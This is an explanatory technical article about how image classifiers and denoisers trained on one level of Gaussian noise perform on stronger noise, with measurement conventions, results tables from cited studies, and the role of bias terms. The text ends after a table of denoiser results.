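# Testing noise-trained classifiers on stronger noise than they were trained on, and when such a test stops being meaningful

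## What does it mean to train on one noise level and test on another?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "teapot". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, until the outputs agree with labels that people have given to a large set of example images. Accuracy is the share of images held back from training on which the output agrees with the label. Two image collections recur in this field. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, and the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

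Real cameras add noise, or random errors in the pixel values, to pictures, and poor light makes it worse. Networks trained only on clean images used to handle noise badly. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared three standard networks of the time with people and found that the networks lost accuracy much faster as noise increased. Adding artificial noise to the training images to address this works well when the test noise matches the training noise. It is harder for a network to handle stronger noise than any it saw in training. Describing such a test requires exact definitions, because researchers measure noise in several ways that do not convert cleanly into each other.

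### Noise and its units

The standard kind is additive Gaussian noise. Write the clean image as a list x of pixel values (three per pixel in a colour image, for red, green and blue). The noisy image is

y = x + σn,

where n is a list of the same length whose entries are independent random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ is the noise level: the standard deviation of the random values added to each pixel. At σ = 0 the image is clean. At any other level, about two thirds of the pixel values move by less than σ, and about one in twenty moves by more than 2σ. The formula leaves x at full strength and puts the noise on top.

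A value of σ means little without the pixel scale. Some programs store pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), some from −1 to 1, and some from 0 to 255. σ grows in proportion to the width of the range, so σ = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale and 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) multiplies σ by 255 to compare a network that works from 0 to 1 with older results. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses the factor of two because its noise-removing model works from −1 to 1 and the earlier results used 0 to 1.

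*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) lists noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 without stating their scale. The omission matters because many training programs rescale the pixels a second time, subtracting the dataset's average and dividing by its spread. Noise of σ = 0.5 is much weaker relative to the picture when it is added after that step than before it.

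### Training with noise

Noise augmentation means adding fresh random noise to training images while keeping their labels. "Fresh" matters: each time an image comes round, the program draws a new noise pattern, so the network cannot simply memorise one noisy copy. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write the procedure as a formula. With f for the network, c for the label and L for the penalty on a wrong answer, training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

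L( f(clip(x + σn)), c )

over all images and all noise patterns. The "clip" step cuts pixel values back to the permitted range, here 0 to 1. Rusak and colleagues add noise to only half the images in each batch and leave the other half clean, to keep accuracy on clean images high.

The two main ways to choose σ are to fix it or to draw a new value for each image from an interval. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, train each network at a single level, such as 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 on the 0 to 1 scale, and then use it at that same level. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw σ uniformly between 0 and an upper bound. Their labels are therefore easy to misread. A network labelled "σ = 0.4" in the work of Ford and colleagues was trained on noise levels from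 0 to 0.4, while one labelled "σ = 0.5" in the work of Cohen and colleagues was trained only at 0.5. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes both schemes on CIFAR-10, with networks trained at a fixed 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 and another trained with σ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

The training range is the set of noise levels that occur in training, whether one fixed level or an interval. An extrapolation test uses the same type of noise at a level above the top of that range. For example, a test at σ = 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale is extrapolation for a network trained at a fixed 0.1, because the test noise is four times the training level. For a network trained on the interval from 0 to 0.5, the same test is inside the training range. It is also not extrapolation for a network trained at a fixed 0.5, because although 0.4 never occurred in training,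 the test noise is weaker than the training noise.

Training on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 practically never includes an image as noisy as those at σ = 0.4. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a few single pixels may change as much as they would at σ = 0.4, but the random variations average out over thousands of pixels. If an image with N pixel values is treated as a point in N-dimensional space, the distance between the clean image and its noisy version is therefore very close to σ√N. Ford and colleagues work this out for CIFAR-10, where N = 3,072. At σ = 0.1 the noisy images lie about 5.54 from the clean one, with a spread of only about 0.07, while at σ = 0.4 the distance is about 22. The two sets of noisy images form thin shells that are far apart, and a network trained at σ = 0.1 has had examples only from the inner shell.

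Much of this vocabulary comes from research on denoisers, networks that output a cleaned image instead of a label. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "training range" and reports tests both inside and beyond it. In one example, the training range is 0 to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale and the test level is 90, nine times the highest training level. Markou's more recent denoiser was trained on levels up to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale and tested on levels up to 0.78, 3.1 times as high.

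A natural baseline for a classifier is chance accuracy, the score it would get by guessing at random. When all classes are equally common, this is one divided by the number of classes, or 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bird, car and oven, so chance accuracy in their test is 6.25%. A score of 12% is therefore only slightly better than guessing on CIFAR-10, but it is 120 times chance accuracy on ImageNet.

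### Signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio

Vision scientists often use another measure. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, mix a picture S with a noise image N in proportions that sum to one:

T = w·S + (1 − w)·N.

The weight w is the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio, or SSNR. It runs from 0 (noise only) to 1 (image only), so a *lower* SSNR means a harder picture, the reverse of σ. One of their networks was trained on SSNR levels from 0.2 to 0.99, so testing it at 0.1 is extrapolation. The noise image N is centred on mid-grey (127.5 on the 0 to 255 scale) with a standard deviation of 255/6, or 42.5.

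The mixture adds noise and also fades the picture. At w = 0.2 the object has a fifth of its original contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 42.5 = 34 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.13 on the 0 to 1 scale. Stretching the mixture to restore the object's full contrast also stretches the noise, to 170 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.67 on the 0 to 1 scale. The equivalent σ is therefore 0.67, and reading the 0.13 as σ would make the picture seem only mildly noisy. In general, the equivalent σ on the 0 to 1 scale is (1 − w)/(6w) for this recipe.

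This conversion matches the ratio of noise to picture, but the inputs still differ. In an SSNR test, the network receives a low-contrast image with almost all pixel values inside the permitted range. In a test at σ = 0.67, it receives a full-contrast image in which many values overshoot the range and are clipped to its limits. A network may well react differently to the two, so SSNR and σ thresholds from different studies are only roughly comparable.

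The picture also fades as noise is added in diffusion models, the image generators that Carlini and colleagues used to remove noise. These models work on mixtures √α·x + √(1 − α)·n. Dividing by √α gives σ² = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1 on the −1 to 1 scale, or 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. Here the conversion is exact, because the procedure rescales the noisy image before the model receives it. Geirhos and colleagues changed contrast less obviously, by cutting it to 30% before adding noise, so their noise levels also understate how strong the noise was relative to the picture.

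### Three changes that are easy to confuse

A test can differ from training in having more noise of the same type, a different type of noise, or damage other than noise. Here, extrapolation means only the first, and results for one are weak evidence about the others.

The best-known failure in this literature involves a change of noise *type*. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and found that its accuracy was at chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount between two fixed bounds. Even networks trained on eight other kinds of distortion reached only 11 to 14% on whichever of these two noise types was left out of training, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that type. But Jang and colleagues later found that their network trained on Gaussian noise performed quite well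 on salt-and-pepper noise, and *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports limited transfer between corruptions, with Gaussian and impulse noise (the family that includes salt-and-pepper) the most compatible pair. These findings do not strictly contradict the first, because they involve different pairs of noise types. None of them directly shows what happens when σ rises and the type stays the same.

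The usual test for different kinds of damage is ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, each at five severities, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Training on noise can lower accuracy on some of these. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with σ between 0 and 0.4, its average accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but its accuracy in artificial fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%.

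A single benchmark score can also combine these changes. The five severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C correspond to σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on the 0 to 1 scale. All five lie inside the training range of Ford and colleagues' network. For a network trained at a fixed 0.1, four of the five require extrapolation, which an average over severities hides. The published files are also compressed as JPEGs. On the most severe Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy when they added the noise themselves and 10% on the compressed files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Someone who saw only the 10% figure might blame the noise level, even though it was within the training range.

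All of these tests measure corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images damaged at random or by ordinary causes such as noise, blur or fog. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small changes chosen deliberately to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. The two kinds of change differ greatly in size. Cohen and colleagues use noise of σ = 0.25 on ImageNet to protect against deliberate changes of length 0.5, in the same distance measure as above. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times as long.

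### The label that the noisy image keeps

Every accuracy figure in such a test assumes that adding noise to an image doesn't change its correct label. If the tester adds noise to a picture of a dog, "dog" still counts as the correct answer. Ford and colleagues say they make this assumption throughout, and they note that work on random corruptions commonly does the same. Noise augmentation also relies on it, since the label c in the training formula stays the same however large σ becomes.

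Other authors build the assumption into their definitions. Rusak and colleagues write that common corruptions "do not change the semantic content" of an image, and *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines them in nearly the same terms. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) makes the assumption a formal mathematical condition, because without it some errors would be unavoidable for any classifier.

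It is reasonable to assume that small deliberate changes leave an image's label correct, because people can't see them. Carlini and colleagues call such changes "imperceptible and hence label-preserving". This reasoning doesn't apply to heavy noise, which anyone can see. At σ = 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, the label is hardly in question. At σ = 1, the typical error in each pixel is as large as the whole distance from black to white, and the assumption becomes doubtful, though the right answer may only have become hard to read rather than changed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind when they remark that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their "class-distinguishing content" is lost. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) deliberately corrupts images to produce uncertain labels. In some of its high-noise settings, a wrong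 label remained plausible for the corrupted image, and networks learned the wrongly labelled examples as easily as the correctly labelled ones.

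## What happens to accuracy when the test noise exceeds the training noise?

Accuracy falls as the test noise rises above the training noise, for two reasons. Stronger noise makes the task harder for every classifier, including one trained on that noise. A classifier trained on weaker noise also does worse than it would have with better-suited training. To tell these losses apart, researchers train several copies of one network, each at a different noise level, and test every copy at every level. The diagonal of the resulting grid shows the copies tested at the level they were trained on. The extrapolation tests, which use stronger noise than the network trained on, are on one side of the diagonal, and the tests on weaker noise are on the other.

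Accuracy falls as noise increases even when each network is tested at the noise level it was trained on. Cohen and colleagues tested networks this way in their main experiments, with σ measured on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83% at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.50 and 47% at 1.00. On ImageNet, it was 67% at 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00. (These figures are for a majority vote over many noisy copies of each picture, a procedure described below.) Between 0.25 and 1.00, accuracy fell by 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet without any extrapolation, so a similar drop in an extrapolation test would not, on its own, show that a network had failed to extrapolate.

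Networks trained only on clean pictures are the limiting case, since any noise lies beyond their training range. Jang and colleagues tested eight standard networks trained this way on 800 pictures from 16 categories. Accuracy in most of them dropped steeply as the SSNR fell from 0.6 to 0.4 (σ rising from about 0.11 to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale). On average they fell to 50% accuracy at an SSNR of 0.535 (σ of about 0.14). At an SSNR of 0.5 and below, their wrong answers strongly favoured a few labels, such as "hare", "cat" and "couch". An earlier paper, *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016), found similar fragility in a network adapted to recognise flowers. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 44% under brightness noise of σ = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale.

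### Training at one level moves the whole curve

Jang and colleagues then trained copies of one of the eight networks, the 19-layer VGG-19, on noisy pictures of the same 16 categories. They trained each copy at a single SSNR level: 1.0 (clean), 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, corresponding to σ of roughly 0, 0.07, 0.17, 0.39, 0.67 and 1.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. The noise was either Gaussian or a cloudier type in which neighbouring pixels vary together. They tested each copy on new pictures with the same type of noise it was trained on, across the full range of SSNR levels. The tests therefore include noise that is stronger than, equal to and weaker than the training noise.

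Copies of the classifier trained on heavier noise tolerated heavier noise in testing. The copy trained at an SSNR of 0.3 tolerated more noise than the one trained at 0.5, which tolerated more than the copy trained on clean pictures. Training changes how much noise it takes to reduce accuracy to chance, but every copy must still reach chance at an SSNR of 0.

The shift had a limit. Jang and colleagues report that at an SSNR of 0.1, the task became too difficult and learning suffered. The network had been trained at that noise level, so this was not a failure to extrapolate. Training on heavier noise therefore stops helping at some point, at least with this network and training method.

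Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, presented the same kind of grid as a set of heat maps. He used an 18-layer residual network and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, one of easily distinguished objects and the other of dog breeds, each with 12,000 to 13,000 training pictures. For each subset, he trained 25 copies of the network on damaged pictures, one for each combination of five kinds of damage and five levels, plus one copy on clean pictures. To make different kinds of damage comparable, he set the levels by structural similarity, a score of how closely the damaged picture resembles the original (1 means identical). For Gaussian noise, the five levels correspond to σ = 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.18 on the 0 to 1 scale.

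Accuracy was highest along the diagonals of the heat maps, so each network did best on noise close to the level it was trained on. But the effect was small when structural similarity was at least 0.5, which for Gaussian noise means σ up to about 0.09. Networks trained at different levels did about equally well in this range, and Akbiyik concluded that there is no particular need to match the level there. Going from 0.03 to 0.09 triples the noise, so some of these cells do test extrapolation, and they show little loss. However, the noise in all of them is mild, and even the heaviest level in the grid, 0.18, is below the 0.25 at which Cohen and colleagues start on ImageNet.

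### Too little training noise usually costs more than too much

If a network is trained at the wrong noise level, it matters whether that level is too low or too high. The best-known evidence comes from randomized smoothing, the method for which Cohen and colleagues trained their networks. Smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A theorem guarantees that no change to the input shorter than a certain radius can alter the vote. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures with a correct vote and a guaranteed radius of at least r.

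In a side experiment, Cohen and colleagues fixed the prediction noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two levels matched, and training below 0.50 seemed to be worse than training above it. The networks trained below 0.50 had to extrapolate to stronger noise than they had seen in training.

Certified accuracy is not ordinary accuracy, but a formula connects them. The guaranteed radius is

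R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.50, a radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least Φ(1), or about 84%. A fall in certified accuracy at that radius therefore means that there are fewer pictures on which the network is right for at least 84% of noise patterns. In one respect the vote makes the task easier than an ordinary test. Each copy carries fresh noise on the same clean picture, so the copies together reveal more than any one of them. A noisy photograph comes with a single noise pattern.

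*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* trains a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers at σ = 0.5, then varies the noise at prediction time. Any prediction noise above 0.5 is therefore stronger than the training noise. The network works best as a smoothed classifier when the prediction noise is close to 0.5, but the curves, plotted against the guaranteed radius, are hard to read as evidence about accuracy. The radius contains σ as a factor, so heavier prediction noise can increase it even while the network makes more mistakes. Only the values at radius zero compare accuracy directly.

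Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, give a much fuller set of numbers, but they add noise inside the network, after the multiplication in each layer, and leave the input image clean. They wanted to know whether networks could run on energy-saving analogue chips with imprecise arithmetic. They trained eleven copies of a six-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at noise levels (σ) from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They then tested each copy at all eleven levels, averaging 50 runs per combination. These σ values refer to the network's internal signals and do not convert to a pixel scale. The results for additive noise were as follows.

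| Test noise (σ, internal signals) | Accuracy of the copy trained without noise | Accuracy of the best copy | Training noise of the best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 80.5% | 99.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 58.8% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 38.7% | 98.4% | 1.0 |

At each of these test levels, the best copy had at least as much noise in training as in the test. The same held in a second version of the experiment, where the noise grew in proportion to the signal and the best training levels were 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0. The last row is weak evidence about the asymmetry because 1.0 was the highest training level tried.

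The table also separates the two losses described at the start. At σ = 1.0, the best copy scores about 1 point less than the best copy without noise, and this loss comes from the noise itself. The copy trained without noise scores another 60 points lower, a loss that better-suited training would have avoided. In the second version of the experiment, the noise itself accounts for a loss of 22 points and the unsuitable training for 57. Qin and Vucinic also found that heavier training noise generally slowed learning, which may be a milder form of the problem Jang and colleagues had at an SSNR of 0.1.

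More recent work with weather damage supports the asymmetry in one case and contradicts it in another. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise 14 classes of traffic sign in 32-by-32-pixel pictures. A separate generator network, trained to imitate snow and rain, added artificial weather to 19,610 clean training pictures. The researchers set the generator to severity 2 or 5 and tested every network at severities from 0 (clean) to 5. Snow and rain are not random noise, so this extrapolation in severity is only a parallel to the noise tests, but it is a close one because the networks trained at severity 2 faced the same kind of weather up to three steps beyond their training level.

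The snow results matched what the earlier work would suggest. One training method picked the most damaging of ten random snow patterns for each picture. With this method, training at severity 5 gave 76.2% accuracy on severity 5 snow, only 2 to 3 percentage points higher than training at severity 2. A second method showed a similar gap.

Rain gave the opposite result. The strongest method searches step by step for the rain pattern that most misleads the network. When tested at severity 5, networks trained this way at severity 2 reached 70.2% accuracy, while those trained at severity 5 reached 62.8%. With randomly drawn rain, the scores were 66.1% and 59.2%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues take this to mean that the best training severity depends on the type of damage.

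They also report that networks trained without any rain scored 57.9% at severity 5, so training on randomly drawn rain of severity 5 gained little more than a point. The gain should have been much larger if the generator's heavy rain had looked like the heavy rain in the test pictures. Perhaps the two shared only a severity label, in which case the result is better evidence about the generator than about the asymmetry. This problem does not arise with noise drawn from a formula, because the experimenter can reproduce the test noise exactly.

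### The cost on clean images

Training only on heavy noise lowers accuracy on clean pictures. In the single-level experiment of Jang and colleagues, the accuracy curves moved down as well as sideways, and the researchers called the drop in accuracy on clean pictures unacceptable for any practical use. Clean pictures are unfamiliar to a network trained only on noisy ones, even though people would find them easier.

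Mixing clean pictures back into the training set helped networks perform well over a wide range of SSNR levels. The largest improvement came from combining clean pictures with noisy ones at an SSNR of 0.2. Jang and colleagues also trained a network on clean pictures and both types of noise, with SSNR levels from 0.2 to 0.99, and it became robust to both types.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues measured how large a share of the training pictures needs to be noisy. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 (scale unstated). They tested nine noisy shares from 0% to 100% and repeated each setting ten times. The network classifies about 93% of clean test pictures correctly when trained only on clean pictures. Training noise of 0.1 left clean accuracy fairly stable, but 0.3 and 0.5 lowered it, and the drop increased with the noisy share.

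Accuracy on noisy pictures rose substantially when only 5% of the training pictures were noisy, and changed little once that share passed about 10%. When salt-and-pepper noise turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, a network trained on clean pictures scored about 25%, and one trained with 10 to 20% noisy pictures scored about 91%. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that a network can gain tolerance of noise without losing accuracy on clean pictures.

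Nearly all of these tests used the same noise level as the training. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested the networks trained at 0.1 on noise of 0.1 and those trained at 0.5 on noise of 0.5, but did not test either group at the other's level. Only the networks trained on clean pictures faced stronger noise than they were trained on. This limits their conclusion that training noise of 0.1 or 0.3 strikes the best balance. The networks trained at 0.5 scored lower on noisy pictures, but they were also tested on stronger noise. We can't tell from this comparison which network would do best if all three faced noise of 0.5, though the grids described above suggest it would be the one trained at 0.5.

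The loss on clean pictures also depends on the task. In Qin and Vucinic's table, a copy trained at σ = 0.4 did best on noiseless tests, though it beat the copy trained without noise by only 0.1 points. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so a network can probably classify them without fine detail. Akbiyik found a trade-off between accuracy on clean and noisy pictures on ImageNet, and recommended a structural similarity of 0.8 as the compromise, which for Gaussian noise is a mild σ of 0.04. Rodner and colleagues saw the same trade-off on pictures of 200 bird species, where small details matter. When they blanked out a random tenth of the input values during training, the network became better under strong noise but worse on clean pictures.

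### One level or a range of levels

A designer who does not know how noisy the test pictures will be can train on many noise levels at once. Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak (2025), in *Learning from Noise*, compared this with training at a single level, using event cameras. An event camera reports brightness changes at each pixel independently instead of recording full pictures. Its noise consists of false reports, so the noise level is measured in false reports per pixel per second (hertz per pixel) instead of σ.

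The researchers trained one group of networks at a fixed noise rate of 1 hertz per pixel, a second at a rate drawn at random for each example, sometimes with no added noise, and a third on the unmodified recordings. The researchers then tested all three groups over a range of noise rates. For an 18-layer convolutional network, the table shows the average accuracy over all test rates, followed by the standard deviation between rates.

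| Dataset | Unmodified recordings | Fixed rate | Varied rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-Cars (2 classes) | 58.6% (8.7) | 78.9% (16.4) | 91.7% (0.4) |
| N-Caltech101 (101 classes) | 52.1% (10.8) | 62.1% (9.7) | 69.5% (0.1) |
| Mini N-ImageNet (100 classes) | 35.5% (8.3) | 39.0% (6.2) | 45.6% (0.3) |

The spreads in brackets matter as much as the averages. Training at a fixed rate mainly helped at test rates near 1 hertz per pixel, and accuracy fell quickly at other rates, which is why the spread on N-Cars is 16 points. On Mini N-ImageNet, the fixed-rate networks also had the lowest accuracy on recordings without added noise. When the training rate varied, accuracy hardly changed from one test rate to another. On recordings without added noise, the networks trained this way were at most 1 point less accurate on average than networks trained on filtered data.

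Training with varied noise rates did not help every design equally. A graph network, which treats the reports as linked points in space and time, scored 71.0% on N-Cars with a fixed rate and 71.4% with varied rates, and its accuracy varied by more than 8 points between test rates in both cases. A vision transformer on N-Caltech101 averaged 66.0% without any noise in training and only modestly higher, 69.6%, with varied rates. Kowalczyk and colleagues suggest that noise hurts the graph network by using up the limited number of links each point can have to its neighbours.

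The fixed-rate networks had to extrapolate at test rates above 1 hertz per pixel. The varied-rate networks were trained on many rates, so their steady accuracy shows that training on a range of rates helps, but it is not in itself evidence of extrapolation.

Results for ordinary pixel noise support the same conclusion. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, the network trained on σ from 0 to 1 performed better than those trained at a fixed level, especially at larger noise levels, and could replace the separate networks for σ of about 0.37 and above. Performance here means accuracy after a smoothing vote, on clean pictures and on pictures altered by an attacker.

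Interval training removes most of the need to extrapolate by raising the maximum training noise, but it reveals little about what happens above the new maximum. It also spreads the training examples thinly across noise levels. With σ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, only one picture in ten has noise above 0.9, so the network trains on few examples near the level where extrapolation begins.

### How far beyond the range accuracy holds

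In *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder*, Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026) deliberately tested classifiers on stronger noise than they were trained on, using driving data rather than images. The classifiers read 32 consecutive time steps of signals such as speed, steering angle and braking, and identify whether a person or one of three driver-assistance systems is in control. The researchers corrupted 85% of training batches at severities 1 to 3 and tested at severities 1 to 5, so the top two levels are extrapolation. They report macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives and gives each class equal weight. On clean data, the three network designs scored 0.90 to 0.93 after clean training and 0.904 to 0.916 after training with corruption.

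Under Gaussian noise combined with a slow drift, scores fell from 0.855–0.865 at severity 1 to 0.805–0.820 at severity 5. When the noise hit related signals together, scores fell even less, from about 0.80 to 0.78. Misaligned timing between signals was far more damaging, with scores of 0.50–0.53 at severity 1 and 0.43–0.46 at severity 5.

Shrestha and Papadopoulos do not make clear whether these scores come from the networks trained with corruption or those trained on clean data. If the networks were trained with corruption, additive noise two steps above the training range did little harm. If they were trained on clean data, every level was beyond the training range, and scores still fell only gradually. On either reading, the kind of damage mattered much more than its severity, because most of the loss from bad timing had occurred by the mildest level.

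As noise moves beyond the training range, accuracy tends to hold for a while and then fall steeply. The MNIST grid shows this most clearly. Compared with the best copy at each level, the copy trained without noise was 0.2 points less accurate at σ = 0.2, 4 points at 0.4, 19 points at 0.6, 40 points at 0.8 and 60 points at 1.0. Most of that gap opened as the noise doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. The eight clean-trained networks that Jang and colleagues tested lost accuracy most steeply between σ of about 0.11 and 0.25, also roughly a doubling. Akbiyik's networks tolerated a tripling of Gaussian noise, but only from 0.03 to 0.09, which is below that steep range.

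Accuracy does not start to fall sharply at a fixed multiple of the training noise. Testing at three times the training noise can be harmless if both levels are mild, but a much smaller increase may greatly reduce accuracy if the training noise is already close to the level where the sharp fall begins. That level depends on the network, the images and the number of classes. The networks tested were small or medium-sized, and none was a large vision-language model, so it is uncertain whether accuracy falls sharply at a similar noise level in such models.

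It may not be possible to tell from a network's confidence that it has reached this part of the curve. In the snow tests of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points at severity 2 and about 20 at severity 5, even for networks trained at severity 5. For networks trained on clean pictures, the gap exceeded 30 points.

The shape of the curve also explains the asymmetry. A network trained on too much noise is tested on easier images than it was trained on, and mixing clean images into the training largely preserves its accuracy at low noise. A network trained on too little noise may be on the steep part of its curve, where a modest error in the expected noise level lowers accuracy by tens of points. When the test noise is uncertain, it is therefore usually safer to overestimate it in training, as long as the noise is not so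 heavy that the network fails to learn.

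## Why does a network fail or succeed beyond its training range?

When a network fails on images with stronger noise than it was trained on, much of the failure comes from constants inside the network whose values suit only the training noise. These images also lie in a part of image space that training never reached, but that alone does not make the network fail. The best evidence for the role of the constants comes from denoisers, where researchers removed them and measured the effect. The evidence for classifiers is thinner, although a short calculation shows that part of the explanation applies to them too.

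### Each noise level has its own shell

At noise level σ, the noisy versions of an image with d pixel values lie in a thin shell around the clean image, at a distance close to σ√d. The squared distance is σ² times a sum of d squared standard normal draws. That sum has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the distance itself has a standard deviation of about σ/√2, regardless of d.

On CIFAR-10, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale moves the shell from a distance of 5.54 to 11.09. This gap is nearly 40 times the larger of the two spreads. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the distances are about 39 and 78, while the spreads stay the same.

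Cohen and colleagues use this geometry to explain why they train with noise. At moderately high σ, clean and noisy images hardly overlap, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on clean images to label noisy ones correctly.

The geometry can't be the whole explanation, because it also separates noise levels that networks handle equally well. At σ = 0.11 the noise has a length of 6.10, nearly eight spreads beyond the shell for 0.1, yet nobody expects accuracy to collapse over such a small step. A network's first layer computes weighted sums of pixel values rather than using the length of the noise directly. If the squared weights add up to 1, the noise adds a normal draw with standard deviation σ to each sum. About 95% of these draws lie between −0.2 and 0.2 at σ = 0.1, and about 68% do at σ = 0.2. The individual sums therefore overlap heavily between the two noise levels,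 even though the images lie on separate shells.

Later steps can make the noise levels distinguishable again. Many networks pass each sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. When the input to a ReLU is pure noise, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. That is 0.04 at σ = 0.1 and 0.08 at σ = 0.2. A single unit's output varies much more than this difference, but averaging over thousands of positions in the image removes most of that variation and leaves a steady shift. A network trained at σ = 0.1 can learn to subtract 0.04, but at σ = 0.2 this removes only half of the shift.

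### The constants inside a denoiser

Most layers do add a learned constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. Mohan and colleagues worked out how these constants affect the output of a denoiser. For a given input y, some ReLUs pass their value on and the others output zero. Once we know which do which, everything else in the network is multiplication and addition, so the output has the form

f(y) = A_y y + b_y.

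A_y is a matrix that multiplies the noisy image, and b_y, the net bias, is what all the constants together add to the output. For a network with three layers,

b_y = b₃ + W₃R₂b₂ + W₃R₂W₂R₁b₁,

where the W are the weights, the b are the constants, and the R are matrices of zeros and ones that record which ReLUs are active. The constants stay fixed after training, but the net bias can still grow. Stronger noise activates a different set of ReLUs, and the constants then reach the output by combinations of paths that training never adjusted.

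Mohan and colleagues measured the net bias of DnCNN, a standard denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, on 100 small patches of photographs. When they trained it on noise levels from 0 to 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, the net bias stayed small throughout. When they trained it only on 0 to 55 or 0 to 30, the net bias was small inside the training range but grew sharply above it. There, the network also removed much less noise than the image contained. Three other designs behaved the same way.

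The stronger evidence comes from removing the constants, since two things can go wrong at the same noise level without one causing the other. Mohan and colleagues trained bias-free versions of all four networks, identical except that no layer added a constant. When trained on noise levels from 0 to 10 and tested at σ = 90, the ordinary DnCNN performed poorly, while the bias-free version matched the best denoisers of the time.

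*WINNet* (Huang and Dragotti, 2021) gives figures for the same comparison. Huang and Dragotti trained both versions of DnCNN on noise levels from 0 to 55 and tested them on 68 photographs. The table shows the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is one-tenth as large. The values for the noisy image follow from σ alone, assuming no clipping.

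| Test noise (σ, 0 to 255 scale) | Noisy image | DnCNN with constants | DnCNN without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.2 | 29.15 | 29.11 |
| 45 | 15.1 | 26.62 | 26.58 |
| 65 | 11.9 | 23.00 | 25.12 |
| 85 | 9.5 | 16.07 | 24.10 |
| 105 | 7.7 | 13.19 | 23.33 |
| 145 | 4.9 | 10.79 | 22.18 |

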